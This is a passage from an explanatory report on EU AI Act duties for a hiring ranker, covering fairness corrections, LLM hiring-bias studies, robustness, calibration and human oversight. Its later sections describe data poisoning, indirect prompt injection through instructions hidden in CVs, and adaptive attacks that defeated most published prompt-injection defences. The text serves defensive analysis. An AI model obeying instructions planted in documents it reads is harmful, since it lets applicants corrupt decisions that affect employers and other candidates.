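Separate cutoffs are legally the most awkward of the three. A man who scores 71 loses his interview while a woman who scores 67 gets one, only because of their sex. EU law generally forbids employers to treat an applicant worse because of sex, and it allows positive action only within limits. In 1995 the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men where women were under-represented. US federal law has forbidden employers since 1991 to use different cutoffs for different races or sexes on employment tests.

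The company could argue that the scores understate women's ability, so that a woman who scores 67 is as able as a man who scores 71, and the lower cutoff only corrects this error. The argument is fair if the company can prove it, but its only evidence may be the same biased hiring records. Article 4a permits the company to use sensitive data to correct bias, but it does not expressly permit employers to apply a different standard to each group.

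Separate cutoffs are also harder to use in practice, because the company has to know every applicant's group for as long as it uses the ranker. With reweighing and training constraints, it needs to know people's groups only while it is building the ranker.

### Where corrections fail

Deleting the sensitive information is the simplest correction, but it often fails because other details act as proxies for it. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote résumés for Singapore without names, adding only languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Language models still inferred ethnicity and gender with scores above 0.9, where 1 is perfect. They inferred ethnicity from languages, and gender from hobbies and activities. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so real résumés would probably reveal less.

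When a company does not know which group each person belongs to, it may guess, for instance from first names. Wrong guesses make discrimination look smaller. Suppose a ranker keeps 10% of one group and 6% of another of the same size, and the company assigns one in five people from each group to the other. It will measure rates of 9.2% and 6.8%, a gap of 2.4 percentage points instead of the real 4.

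Correcting for each group separately can miss discrimination against combinations of groups. Suppose a ranker keeps 12% of men with local degrees and of women with foreign degrees, but 8% of men with foreign degrees and of women with local ones. If the four groups are equally large, it keeps 10% of men, women, local graduates and foreign graduates, so comparing by sex or by degree alone shows no difference. Correcting for the combinations is harder, partly because they contain fewer people and partly because their base rates differ at least as much as those of the broader groups, as Bell and colleagues prove. In the census data on income, the most accurate model had an error-rate gap of 0.16 when Cruz and Hardt compared two racial groups and 0.38 when they compared four.

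Corrections can also stop working when the applicants change. Suppose the company equalised the predictive values in the ten-years'-experience example at 0.8 by letting through 20% of unqualified older applicants and 5% of unqualified younger ones. Another employer then uses the same software for a job that needs a rare certificate, and only a fifth of each group is qualified. The predictive value drops to 0.5 for older applicants but stays at 0.8 for younger ones. This does not happen with every correction. Cruz and Hardt cite work suggesting that fairness constraints in training can help a model handle new data.

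### Equally accurate models that discriminate less

The methods above start from one model and give up some accuracy to make it fairer. Developers can often sacrifice less accuracy by training a large number of models and choosing one whose mistakes fall more evenly across groups. This is possible because many models can be equally accurate on the same task while making different mistakes, which researchers call model multiplicity.

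| Version of the ranker | Qualified men invited (of 72) | Qualified women invited (of 48) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 (67%) | 24 (50%) | 92.4% |
| Original with separate cutoffs | 42 (58%) | 28 (58%) | 92.0% |
| Another model, one cutoff | 43 (60%) | 29 (60%) | 92.4% |

The model in the last row makes as many mistakes as the original, but different ones. Because it applies one rule to everybody, and the company uses people's sex only to choose between models, it also avoids much of the legal trouble with separate cutoffs.

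*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that with some effort a company will almost certainly find a less discriminatory model, unless it happens to have built the best one already. Finding the least discriminatory model is much harder. The search is routine. The developer varies the random starting point, the settings, the type of model and the information the model uses, then compares accuracy and gaps between groups. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) gives the example of two common model types that reach similar accuracy in quite different ways.

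The idea matters in American law because a person who challenges a hiring practice can win by showing that an alternative would have served the employer equally well with less harm to the group. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) notes that various federal and state regulators had told firms to search for such alternatives during development. The EU's AI Act does not explicitly require this search. But if fifty retraining runs would produce an equally accurate ranker with a smaller gap, the company will find it hard to claim that it reduced the risk "as far as technically feasible" if it never tried them.

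If the company picks the best of 200 models on a test with only 48 qualified women, that model's gap may be small only by chance, so the company should check it on fresh data. Biased labels can also make a fairer model look less accurate than it is, so the company may discard it.

The search also does not avoid the trade-off that Cruz and Hardt measured. They trained 50 versions of every type of model with random settings, and none gave a clearly better combination of accuracy and equal error rates than applying separate cutoffs for each group to the most accurate model. The advantage of searching is that the chosen model does not require data on anyone's group.

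### How language models treat applicants

Many newer hiring tools use a large language model, which the company did not train and can't easily reweigh. Researchers test these models with pairs of applications that are identical except for a sign of race or gender, usually the name. If the model accepts one and rejects the other, only that sign can explain it. The test doesn't require knowing who is qualified, so unequal base rates do not affect it.

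In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants, based on real American advertisements for entry-level jobs. The models decided, yes or no, whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted applicants with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. A large field experiment had found a slightly smaller gap, 1.6 points, among human recruiters. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference.

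The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of twelve newer models, ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap. One of these, GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, was also neutral on race. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then became more precise, but they did not test this, and only one of their models dates from 2023. A gap in either direction is unequal treatment. If each group had 200,000 applicants a year, a two-point gap would mean 4,000 fewer interviews for one of them.

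Other experiments found results that favoured men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by between 1% and 2.8%. Besides the names, the wording also differed, with words like "decisive" in men's résumés and "empathetic" in women's. When the researchers tested the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns, the wording raised men's estimates in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role they tested, while the name, title and pronouns clearly did so in four.

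In Singapore, Tan and colleagues found that 18 models tended to rank résumés highest when they suggested a Chinese or Caucasian man and lowest when they suggested a Malay or Indian applicant. Malay women came last when the models scored résumés one at a time. A company that tested its ranker only with Black and white American names would not have detected these differences.

The wording of the employer's job advertisement can also affect candidates' scores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied this wording for six models that anyone can download. Assertive, stereotypically masculine language lowered the scores of female candidates, and warmer language partly reversed the effect. Coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of non-white candidates by more. The software company does not write these advertisements, so it would have to test the ranker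 on advertisements in many styles.

These results are compatible, since the studies used different models, countries, cues and questions. But they make it hard to say that a given model "is biased against women" without naming the task, because the same model might invite women more often and suggest paying them less.

### Attempts to fix the models

The easiest fix is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried four such instructions, which nearly eliminated the gaps between races and genders in a simple test. They then added ordinary details, such as the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions in place, one model's gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates rose from 2% to 11%. Across all the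 tests, the largest gaps reached about 12%, and they consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

Asking models for reasons was no more reliable. For three commercial models, step-by-step reasoning removed the racial gap at first, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. When Tan and colleagues asked their models to give reasons, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups grew slightly, from 0.065 to 0.072 when the models compared two résumés, although some models improved.

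The bias was not visible in the model's reasoning either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic details changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

They had more success by changing the model's internal calculations. A language model represents a text as long lists of numbers, and a concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in the space these numbers describe. The method has three steps:

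1. Feed the model texts about men and texts about women, and subtract one group's average numbers from the other's. The difference gives the gender direction.
2. Find the midpoint between the two averages along that direction.
3. Whenever the model reads an application, move its numbers to the midpoint along that direction and leave everything else unchanged.

If texts about women averaged 2 on this scale and texts about men 6, the method would set every application to 4. The researchers did the same for race. Across four downloadable models, the remaining gaps were typically below 1% and always below 2.5%. The method also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network, even though the researchers had derived the direction from separate, invented texts. On a general knowledge test, scores fell by about one point or less for three of the models and by 3.7 points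 for the fourth.

This is the most promising fix so far, but a provider can apply it only to a model whose internal numbers it can change, which rules out most commercial models that companies rent over the internet. Karvonen and Marks also tested it only on two races and two genders, not on age, disability or pregnancy.

Removing the gender direction might not solve the career-break problem either. It should help if the model marks down a gap in employment because the gap suggests that the applicant is a woman. But if the model marks down gaps for men and women alike, the penalty will remain, and women will still lose more interviews because they take more career breaks. A test that swaps only names would not detect this, because both CVs in each pair have the same career history. The company would have to compare CVs with and without the break, and then decide whether a break helps predict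 how well a person would do the job.

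## Can a system withstand unfamiliar inputs and attacks?

A ranker that treats applicants fairly in tests can still go wrong when a CV looks unlike anything in its training data, or when somebody has tampered with the CV. Developers can protect a system against changes they can describe precisely in advance, though this usually makes the system somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. They mostly have to handle unforeseen changes by spotting doubtful cases and passing them to a person. Deliberate attacks are the hardest to deal with, because an attacker can study a defence and work around it.

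### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It sets no figure for any of the three, but requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 omits "as possible" and requires them to be "resilient" to outsiders' attempts to alter their use, output or performance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) links robustness to unintended causes and cybersecurity to deliberate ones. For example, a scanner that blurs a CV creates a robustness problem, while an applicant who manipulates the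 file creates a cybersecurity problem.

The duty on attacks is worded more strictly than the duty in paragraph 4, because it lacks the words "as possible". But it seems unlikely to be absolute, since no developer can guarantee protection against every attack and paragraph 5 also calls for solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Paragraph 4 uses the word "possible", which the legislators replaced with "technically feasible" in Article 9. On a strict reading, the company would therefore have to do more about blurred scans than about discrimination, which is very unlikely to have been the intention.

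Paragraph 4 suggests redundancy, such as a backup, as one way to achieve robustness. The ranker's second CV reader, described earlier, is an example. Redundancy works best when the two parts fail on different inputs, but they often fail on the same ones. The second reader failed on a quarter of the CVs that the first one garbled, presumably because those CVs are hard for both.

Under Article 13, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the provider must also give deployers instructions that state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity it has tested, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. If the company has tested its ranker only on typed CVs in English, it should say so.

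The 2026 amendment added another way for some high-risk systems to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting them if it fulfils certain conditions in that law. This does not apply to the accuracy and robustness requirements, as the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman shows.

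### Robust in what respect, and against what?

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can assess robustness without first specifying which aspect of performance must stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it must withstand ("robustness to what"). Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model, so a system that is robust in one setting may not be in another.

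The ranker shows why the first question matters. If an update lowers every applicant's score by two points, the ranking stays the same and nobody loses an interview. Now suppose a fault lowers only the scores of scanned CVs by two points. The average score barely moves, but scanned applicants just above rank 100 drop below it and lose their interviews. A company that measured the stability of scores would get a false alarm from the first change and might miss the second.

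Tamponi and colleagues illustrate the second question by comparing two studies of medical image software. One team tested software for detecting kidney cancer in tissue slides against six kinds of deliberate manipulation, most at several strengths. The other trained software to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays. Both teams measured how well their software distinguished sick patients from healthy ones before and after the change, but neither result shows how the software would handle the other kind of change.

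The comparison supports the argument but also exposes a risk in it. Tissue slides vary between hospitals too, and somebody could manipulate an X-ray. If each provider decides which changes matter for its product, it can pick the ones the product already handles. Article 15 gives some protection against this because it requires high-risk systems to cope with both accidents and attacks.

Tamponi and colleagues want standards bodies to make more of these choices. They propose general standards for shared terms and principles, more detailed standards listing the relevant changes for each field, and a repository of recommended tests that providers can help update. For now, the work is mostly general. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft on statistical methods, but it covers only neural networks. European standardisers first planned to cover accuracy and robustness in one document, ISS's *prSRPS EN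 18229-2* (2025), on which comments closed in January 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists robustness as a separate project, begun on 4 August 2026, less than 16 months before the duties start to apply to the ranker.

### Training on the worst case

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that causes a model to make a mistake. The main defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Adversarial training looks for the model with the smallest average error after someone has made the worst permitted change to each example:

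minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

Here x is the input, y is the right answer, θ stands for the numbers inside the model, and L measures how wrong the model is. δ is the change to the input, and ε limits its size. Training alternates between finding the change that most increases the current model's error and adjusting the model to do better on the changed input.

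Suppose one model has an average error score of 0.1 on ordinary inputs and 2.0 on the worst-case versions of those inputs, while another has scores of 0.3 and 0.6. Ordinary training selects the first model, and adversarial training selects the second because its worst-case error is lower. Adversarial training can therefore, by design, produce a model that makes larger errors on ordinary inputs.

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, shows how much defences have improved. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, and lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. An undefended model on the list is right 94.78% of the time on ordinary pictures and 0% under attack. Under attack, an early adversarially trained model from 2018 is right 44.04% of the time, and the current leader is right 73.71%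 of the time. Training the leader took an extra 300 million synthetic images.

The next table compares the leading defended models on three tests with the best undefended models. The undefended models' accuracy comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). CIFAR-100 has 100 kinds of object, and ImageNet has 1,000.

| Test | Largest change per colour value | Best undefended model, ordinary pictures | Most robust model, ordinary pictures | Most robust model, under attack |
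|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 | 99.5% | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 of 255 | 96.1% | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 4 of 255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The gap on ordinary pictures is partly due to the better designs of the leading undefended models. To isolate the effect of the defence, Bunzel compared defended models with undefended ones of the same design. The average drop in accuracy ranged from 4 to 14 percentage points across four tests, and was 8.5 points on ImageNet. These figures are approximate because the results for undefended models come from papers and software libraries that did not all train or test in the same way.

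Progress on this ranking has also slowed. Bunzel found no models on it from after 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still put the same model first on CIFAR-10. Researchers may have improved other models without submitting them.

Whether the defence is worth its cost depends on how often attacks happen. Let a be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. On CIFAR-10, the undefended model on the ranking gets 94.78% of the other inputs right and the defended one gets 93.68%, so the defended model makes fewer mistakes overall once

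73.71 × a > 1.10 × (1 − a)

which happens when a is above about 1.5%. If the developer could otherwise have used the best undefended model, and attacks defeat that one completely too, the break-even point is about 7%. On ImageNet it is about 16%. A hiring tool that meets one manipulated file in a thousand would make more mistakes with such a defence than without it. For a face-recognition gate at a border, where one successful attack may matter more than many false alarms, counting mistakes is the wrong test.

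### Certified robustness

A high score under attack shows only that the attacks in the test failed. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee instead. The developer adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer as the system's output. If that answer is much more common than any other, no small change to the input can change the output.

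The guarantee is a distance, the certified radius:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

The strength of the noise is σ. The most common answer comes up with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

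The answer stays the same as long as the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is smaller than 0.64. This holds for any method of attack, including those not yet invented. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guarantee covers a change of up to 0.64 to a single value, or of about 0.012 to all of them at once. The latter is about 3 steps out of 255, well below the 8 that RobustBench allows. A typical ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values, so the same limit covers less than half a step for each if they all change at once.

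The certificate leaves out a good deal:

- It shows that the answer is stable, which is no use if the answer is wrong.
- It covers one input at a time, so the developer cannot infer the radius for the next one.
- It does not cover changes that are small to a person but large in numbers, such as moving a photograph a little to the left.
- The developer can only estimate p_A and p_B from a limited number of noisy copies, so the certificate carries a small chance of error, like other statistical bounds from tests.

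More noise can widen the radius, but it also makes the model less accurate. Computation is also a burden, since one decision may require running the model thousands of times.

For the ranker, the method could protect the part that reads scanned pages. It does not transfer directly to the part that scores text, because words can't be changed by fractions. Researchers have developed guarantees against swapping words for synonyms, but these no longer apply if an applicant adds a paragraph.

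Other methods prove robustness by calculating what the model can output for every permitted change to its input. RobustBench marks one CIFAR-10 model as provably robust in this way. This old, small model classifies 44.73% of ordinary pictures correctly, and provably classifies 32.24% correctly under attack.

### Changes that nobody intended

Most unfamiliar inputs don't come from attackers. Applicants may switch to a new CV template, an employer may start hiring nurses as well as accountants, or half the applicants may start polishing their letters with a chatbot, so that good prose no longer reveals much about the writer. Such changes are called distribution shift. Adversarial training does little to protect against most of them, because they are large and have no fixed limit.

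Accuracy can drop substantially even when the new data look similar. In 2019 researchers in Berkeley built a new test set for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. WILDS, a benchmark that Tamponi and colleagues mention for testing such shifts, tests software that looks for tumours in tissue slides. With ordinary training, the software was right about 93% of the time on slides from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but only about 70% of the time on slides from a new hospital.

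The usual remedy is data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the data. The company could print each of its 50,000 past applications in four layouts, blur some of the pages, and train on all 200,000 copies with the original answers. This trains the model to ignore layout when predicting who is qualified. In the tumour task, researchers recovered much of the loss by randomly varying the colour of the stain, which differs between hospitals.

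This works when the developer knows what will vary and can imitate it. The company can generate thousands of new layouts, but it can't generate a nurse's career from an accountant's CV. Some alterations also change the right answer, since a CV with one job deleted might describe someone who is no longer qualified.

The company can at least estimate how well the reader will handle layouts it has never seen. It trains the reader on three of the four layouts, tests it on the fourth, and repeats this with each layout left out in turn. If the reader garbles 0.5% of CVs in familiar layouts and 6% in the layout left out, 6% is the better guide to how it will perform when a new template becomes popular.

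### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system that cannot handle an unfamiliar input may still be able to flag it. A simple detector flags inputs for which the model gives no answer a high probability. Another measures how far the input is from the training examples in the model's internal representation, and flags anything beyond a set distance.

A model's confidence is a weak signal of whether an input is unfamiliar, because models often assign high confidence to inputs they weren't trained to handle. Measuring an input's distance from the training data works better when the input is obviously out of place, such as an invoice uploaded as a CV. Unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data are harder to detect. For example, a foreign nursing diploma may use the same words as a local one but qualify its holder for different work.

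False alarms are also a problem, because unfamiliar inputs are usually rare. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 applicants for a vacancy have CVs unlike any in the ranker's training data, and the detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It flags 9 unfamiliar CVs and about 50 ordinary ones, so about five in six alarms are false. A recruiter who has to open 59 CVs to find 9 unfamiliar ones may soon stop checking the flags. The flagged group may also include many people who trained abroad, and if recruiters treat a flag as a bad sign, the safeguard will lead to discrimination against them.

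### Calibration and abstention

A model can also flag familiar cases that are too close to call, provided that its probabilities mean what they appear to mean. A model is calibrated if, among all the applicants to whom it gives a 70% chance of being qualified, about 70% are. To check, the developer sorts cases by stated probability and compares each group with the facts. For the usual vacancy with 120 qualified applicants, the result might be:

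| Average stated chance | Applicants | Actually qualified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 72 (72%) | 18 points |
| 40% | 100 | 28 (28%) | 12 points |
| 3% | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 0.5 points |

A common summary, the expected calibration error, weights each gap by the share of cases in the group. Here it is 0.1 × 18 + 0.1 × 12 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.4 points. This average is low even though the error is 18 points among the applicants whom the employer will invite.

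Miscalibration is one of the easier faults to repair. The company uses applications held out of training to learn how to adjust the model's predictions, for example from 90% to 72% and from 40% to 28%, without changing the order of the applicants. The repair lasts only as long as new applicants resemble those in the sample. Calibration alone also does not make a model useful. If the overall rate were 12%, a model that gave every applicant a 12% chance would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish between them.

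With calibrated probabilities, the developer can have the system abstain, which means giving no answer and referring the case to a person. A simple rule is to abstain when the expected cost of a wrong decision exceeds the cost of human review. If a wrong decision costs €200 and a recruiter's reading of the CV costs €10, the system should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 10/200, or 5%. If the probabilities are poorly calibrated, the system can decide cases it should have referred, such as one where the estimated chance of error is 3% but the real chance is 10%.

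The ranker in the accuracy example made 76 errors on 1,000 applicants. Suppose 46 of those errors were among the 150 applicants nearest the cutoff. If the ranker abstains on these 150, it makes 30 errors on the other 850, and its accuracy rises from 92.4% to 96.5%. The provider has to report both the accuracy and the share of cases decided, because any system can look excellent if it decides only the easy cases. Whether the other 46 errors are avoided depends on the recruiter who receives the 150 cases.

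### Conformal prediction

Calibration is something the developer measures and hopes will last. Conformal prediction comes with a guarantee, and it works with any model, including a bad one. Instead of a single answer, the system gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The simplest version takes four steps:

1. Set aside n cases with known answers that the model did not see in training. These are the calibration cases.
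2. Score each by how badly the model did: 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer.
3. Choose an error rate α, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. Take the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, and call it q.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose score would be q or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.

The guarantee is

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

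If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 1 − α chance of falling within the first (n + 1) × (1 − α) places.

Suppose the company sets aside nine applicants and accepts an error rate of 20%. Their scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth score, 0.60, and the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.40. The model gives one new applicant a 90% chance of being qualified, so her set contains only "qualified". It gives another a 55% chance, which leaves 45% for "not qualified". Her set contains both answers, so the ranker refers her to the recruiter.

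Nine cases are enough for an illustration, but a product needs more. The 80% is an average over all the calibration samples the company might have drawn. With nine cases, the rate its customers actually get could easily be from 57% to 96%. With 1,000 cases, it would probably be between 78% and 82%.

More importantly, the guarantee is an average over all applicants. Suppose the company chooses an error rate of 10%, and the sets contain the right answer for all 880 unqualified applicants but for only 20 of the 120 qualified ones. The sets are then right for 900 of the 1,000 applicants, which meets the guarantee, but the ranker has wrongly ruled out 100 qualified people. The company can prevent this by calibrating separately on qualified applicants, and separately for each group it wants to protect. It then needs enough calibration cases from every group, and these are hard to get for small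 groups.

The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. Suppose the company calibrates the sets to be right 90% of the time on office jobs, and then 30% of applications come from a new field in which they are right only 60% of the time. The overall rate falls to 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%, and the output doesn't show the drop. If the company knows how the mix has changed, it can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new applicants, but it can't do that for a field it has no cases from. The guarantee also fails against an attacker, who picks inputs because they are untypical. And the sets reproduce any prejudice in the hiring records that supply the "right answers".

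### Poisoned data and hidden instructions

Some attacks start before the system is in use. In data poisoning, an attacker manipulates the training data so that the model learns something false or behaves badly in particular situations. The ranker is vulnerable because it learns from documents that strangers submit. The company can record where each application came from, limit how much any one source contributes, and compare each retrained model with the previous one on a fixed set of trusted cases. These checks are better at catching crude manipulation than careful manipulation that doesn't affect performance on ordinary cases.

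One defence guarantees a limit on the effect of manipulated training records. The company splits its 50,000 applications into 50 fixed parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote. A manipulated record can affect only the model trained on its part. If 38 models vote to keep an applicant and 12 vote against, an attacker would have to tamper with at least 13 parts even to force a tie. Splitting the data reduces accuracy, because each model learns from 1,000 applications instead of 50,000.

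If the company builds the ranker on a language model, a CV can also contain instructions to the model, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. This is possible because the model receives the company's instructions and the applicant's text in the same form and cannot reliably tell them apart. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in documents, filter suspicious text, or restrict what the model can do. Restricting the model is the most dependable option because it does not require recognising the attack. For example, one component could extract facts such as years of experience into fixed fields, and a separate scorer could receive only those fields. An instruction in the CV could still corrupt a field, but it could not directly set the score.

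### Defences under adaptive testing

Researchers usually test a new defence against known attacks, but a real attacker will adapt to the defence, so a serious test has to adapt too. For some models, RobustBench lists accuracy under both a standard attack and an adapted one, and the difference varies widely. When testers adapted their attack, one model near the top fell from 75.28% to 73.10%, another from 71.28% to 64.20%, and a third from 18.50% to 7.40%. Four other published defences keep less than 1.5% accuracy even under the standard attack. The leading ImageNet model in the table above uses the same technique as the model that fell to 73.10%. Its 62.1% comes from the standard attack alone, so it is probably a little too high.

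A developer's own adaptive test is not conclusive either. In 2020, other researchers re-examined a group of recent defences and broke many that had passed their inventors' adaptive tests. An inventor who wants a defence to work may stop attacking it too early.

Defences for language models have done worse. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities reported on 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. By adapting their attacks to the defences, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. A provider that relies on a filter because its supplier measured a 1% failure rate should therefore ask who tested the filter and whether they knew how it worked.

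### The draft cybersecurity standard

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft from May 2026, is meant to turn paragraph 5 of Article 15 into specific requirements. The provider first describes the system's circumstances and identifies its vulnerabilities, the threats to it and the resulting risks. It then selects measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with the model itself or with ready-made components), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. For each of these, the draft has separate requirements to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem, where "control" means limiting the consequences of an attack over time. Against poisoned applications, the company might check its sources, compare models after retraining, withdraw a suspect version, retrain without the bad records, and cap the influence of any single source from then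 on.

A separate chapter covers testing, including resistance to poisoning, adversarial tests and red teaming. It also covers the criteria for passing and how much the tester assumes the attacker knows, the point on which many published defences failed.

One of the draft's principles is that it "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". Another lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible for prompt injection, which has no complete defence. But "reasonably attainable" is looser than "technically feasible" in Article 9, and a provider could use it to avoid techniques that are feasible but expensive. The catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, but the text may still change.

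## Do explanations and human overseers catch the remaining errors?

Several of the safeguards described so far hand some cases to a person. The applicant ranker, for example, sends the recruiter CVs with impossible dates and applicants too close to the cutoff. In experiments, people catch some of a system's errors, but they also accept a lot of wrong advice and overturn a lot of right advice, so their review can add more errors than it removes. Explaining the system's output sometimes helps them, but on average it has made little difference.

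### What Articles 13 and 14 require

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must also describe the system's technical means of explaining its output, but only "where applicable". So the company could probably sell the ranker without an explanation tool if recruiters had another way to interpret a score, such as a table showing how many applicants with each score turned out to be qualified.

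Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively while the system is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, or over-reliance on the output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
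- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

The provider can build oversight measures into the product where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the ranker's screen could show a CV before its score, and the manual could tell employers how much time a recruiter needs. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under the law.

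*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites Article 26, which requires deployers, in this case the employer, to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. A junior recruiter may have an override button but never dare to use it if her manager expects her to invite the top 100.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems "effectively", so a person who approves everything is not enough. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 with the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" and seems at first to require only that a person take part. However, the AI Act sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

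*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says that effective human oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Some of the ranker's errors may not be detectable. In the earlier accuracy example, 48 of its 76 errors were qualified people ranked below the top 100. A recruiter who reads only the top 100 can find at most the other 28, however careful she is.

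### How to calculate a Shapley value

Explanation tools are supposed to make errors easier to notice. Many of them use attribution, which divides a system's output among the features of the input, such as an applicant's experience and education. The best-known tool, SHAP, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The Shapley value of feature i is

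φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and S is any set of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the system's average output when the features in S have this applicant's values and the others vary. The second bracket is the change in that average when feature i is added to S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is thus the average change from revealing a feature, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features.

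Suppose the ranker uses only two features, and the four kinds of applicant are equally common:

| | No career break | Career break |
|---|---|---|
| Long experience | 90 | 50 |
| Short experience | 40 | 20 |

The average score is 50. People with long experience average 70, and people with a career break average 35. One applicant has both, so she also scores 50.

- **Experience:** revealing it first raises the average from 50 to 70, a change of 20. Revealing it after the break raises the average from 35 to 50, a change of 15. The Shapley value is 17.5.
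- **Career break:** revealing it first lowers the average from 50 to 35, a change of −15. Revealing it after experience lowers the average from 70 to 50, a change of −20. The Shapley value is −17.5.

The two values add up to zero, the difference between her score and the average. This explanation is useful because it shows a large penalty for the career break that her score of 50 alone doesn't show.

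Two features need only four averages. Thirty features need more than a billion, so in practice SHAP estimates the values from a sample.

### Are explanations faithful to the model?

An explanation can follow the formula exactly and still mislead. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a two-feature example that, converted into scores for the ranker, looks like this:

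| | No career break | Career break |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 50 | 40 |
| No degree | 10 | 40 |

Every applicant with a career break scores 40, with or without a degree. An applicant with a degree and a career break would have scored 50 without the break.

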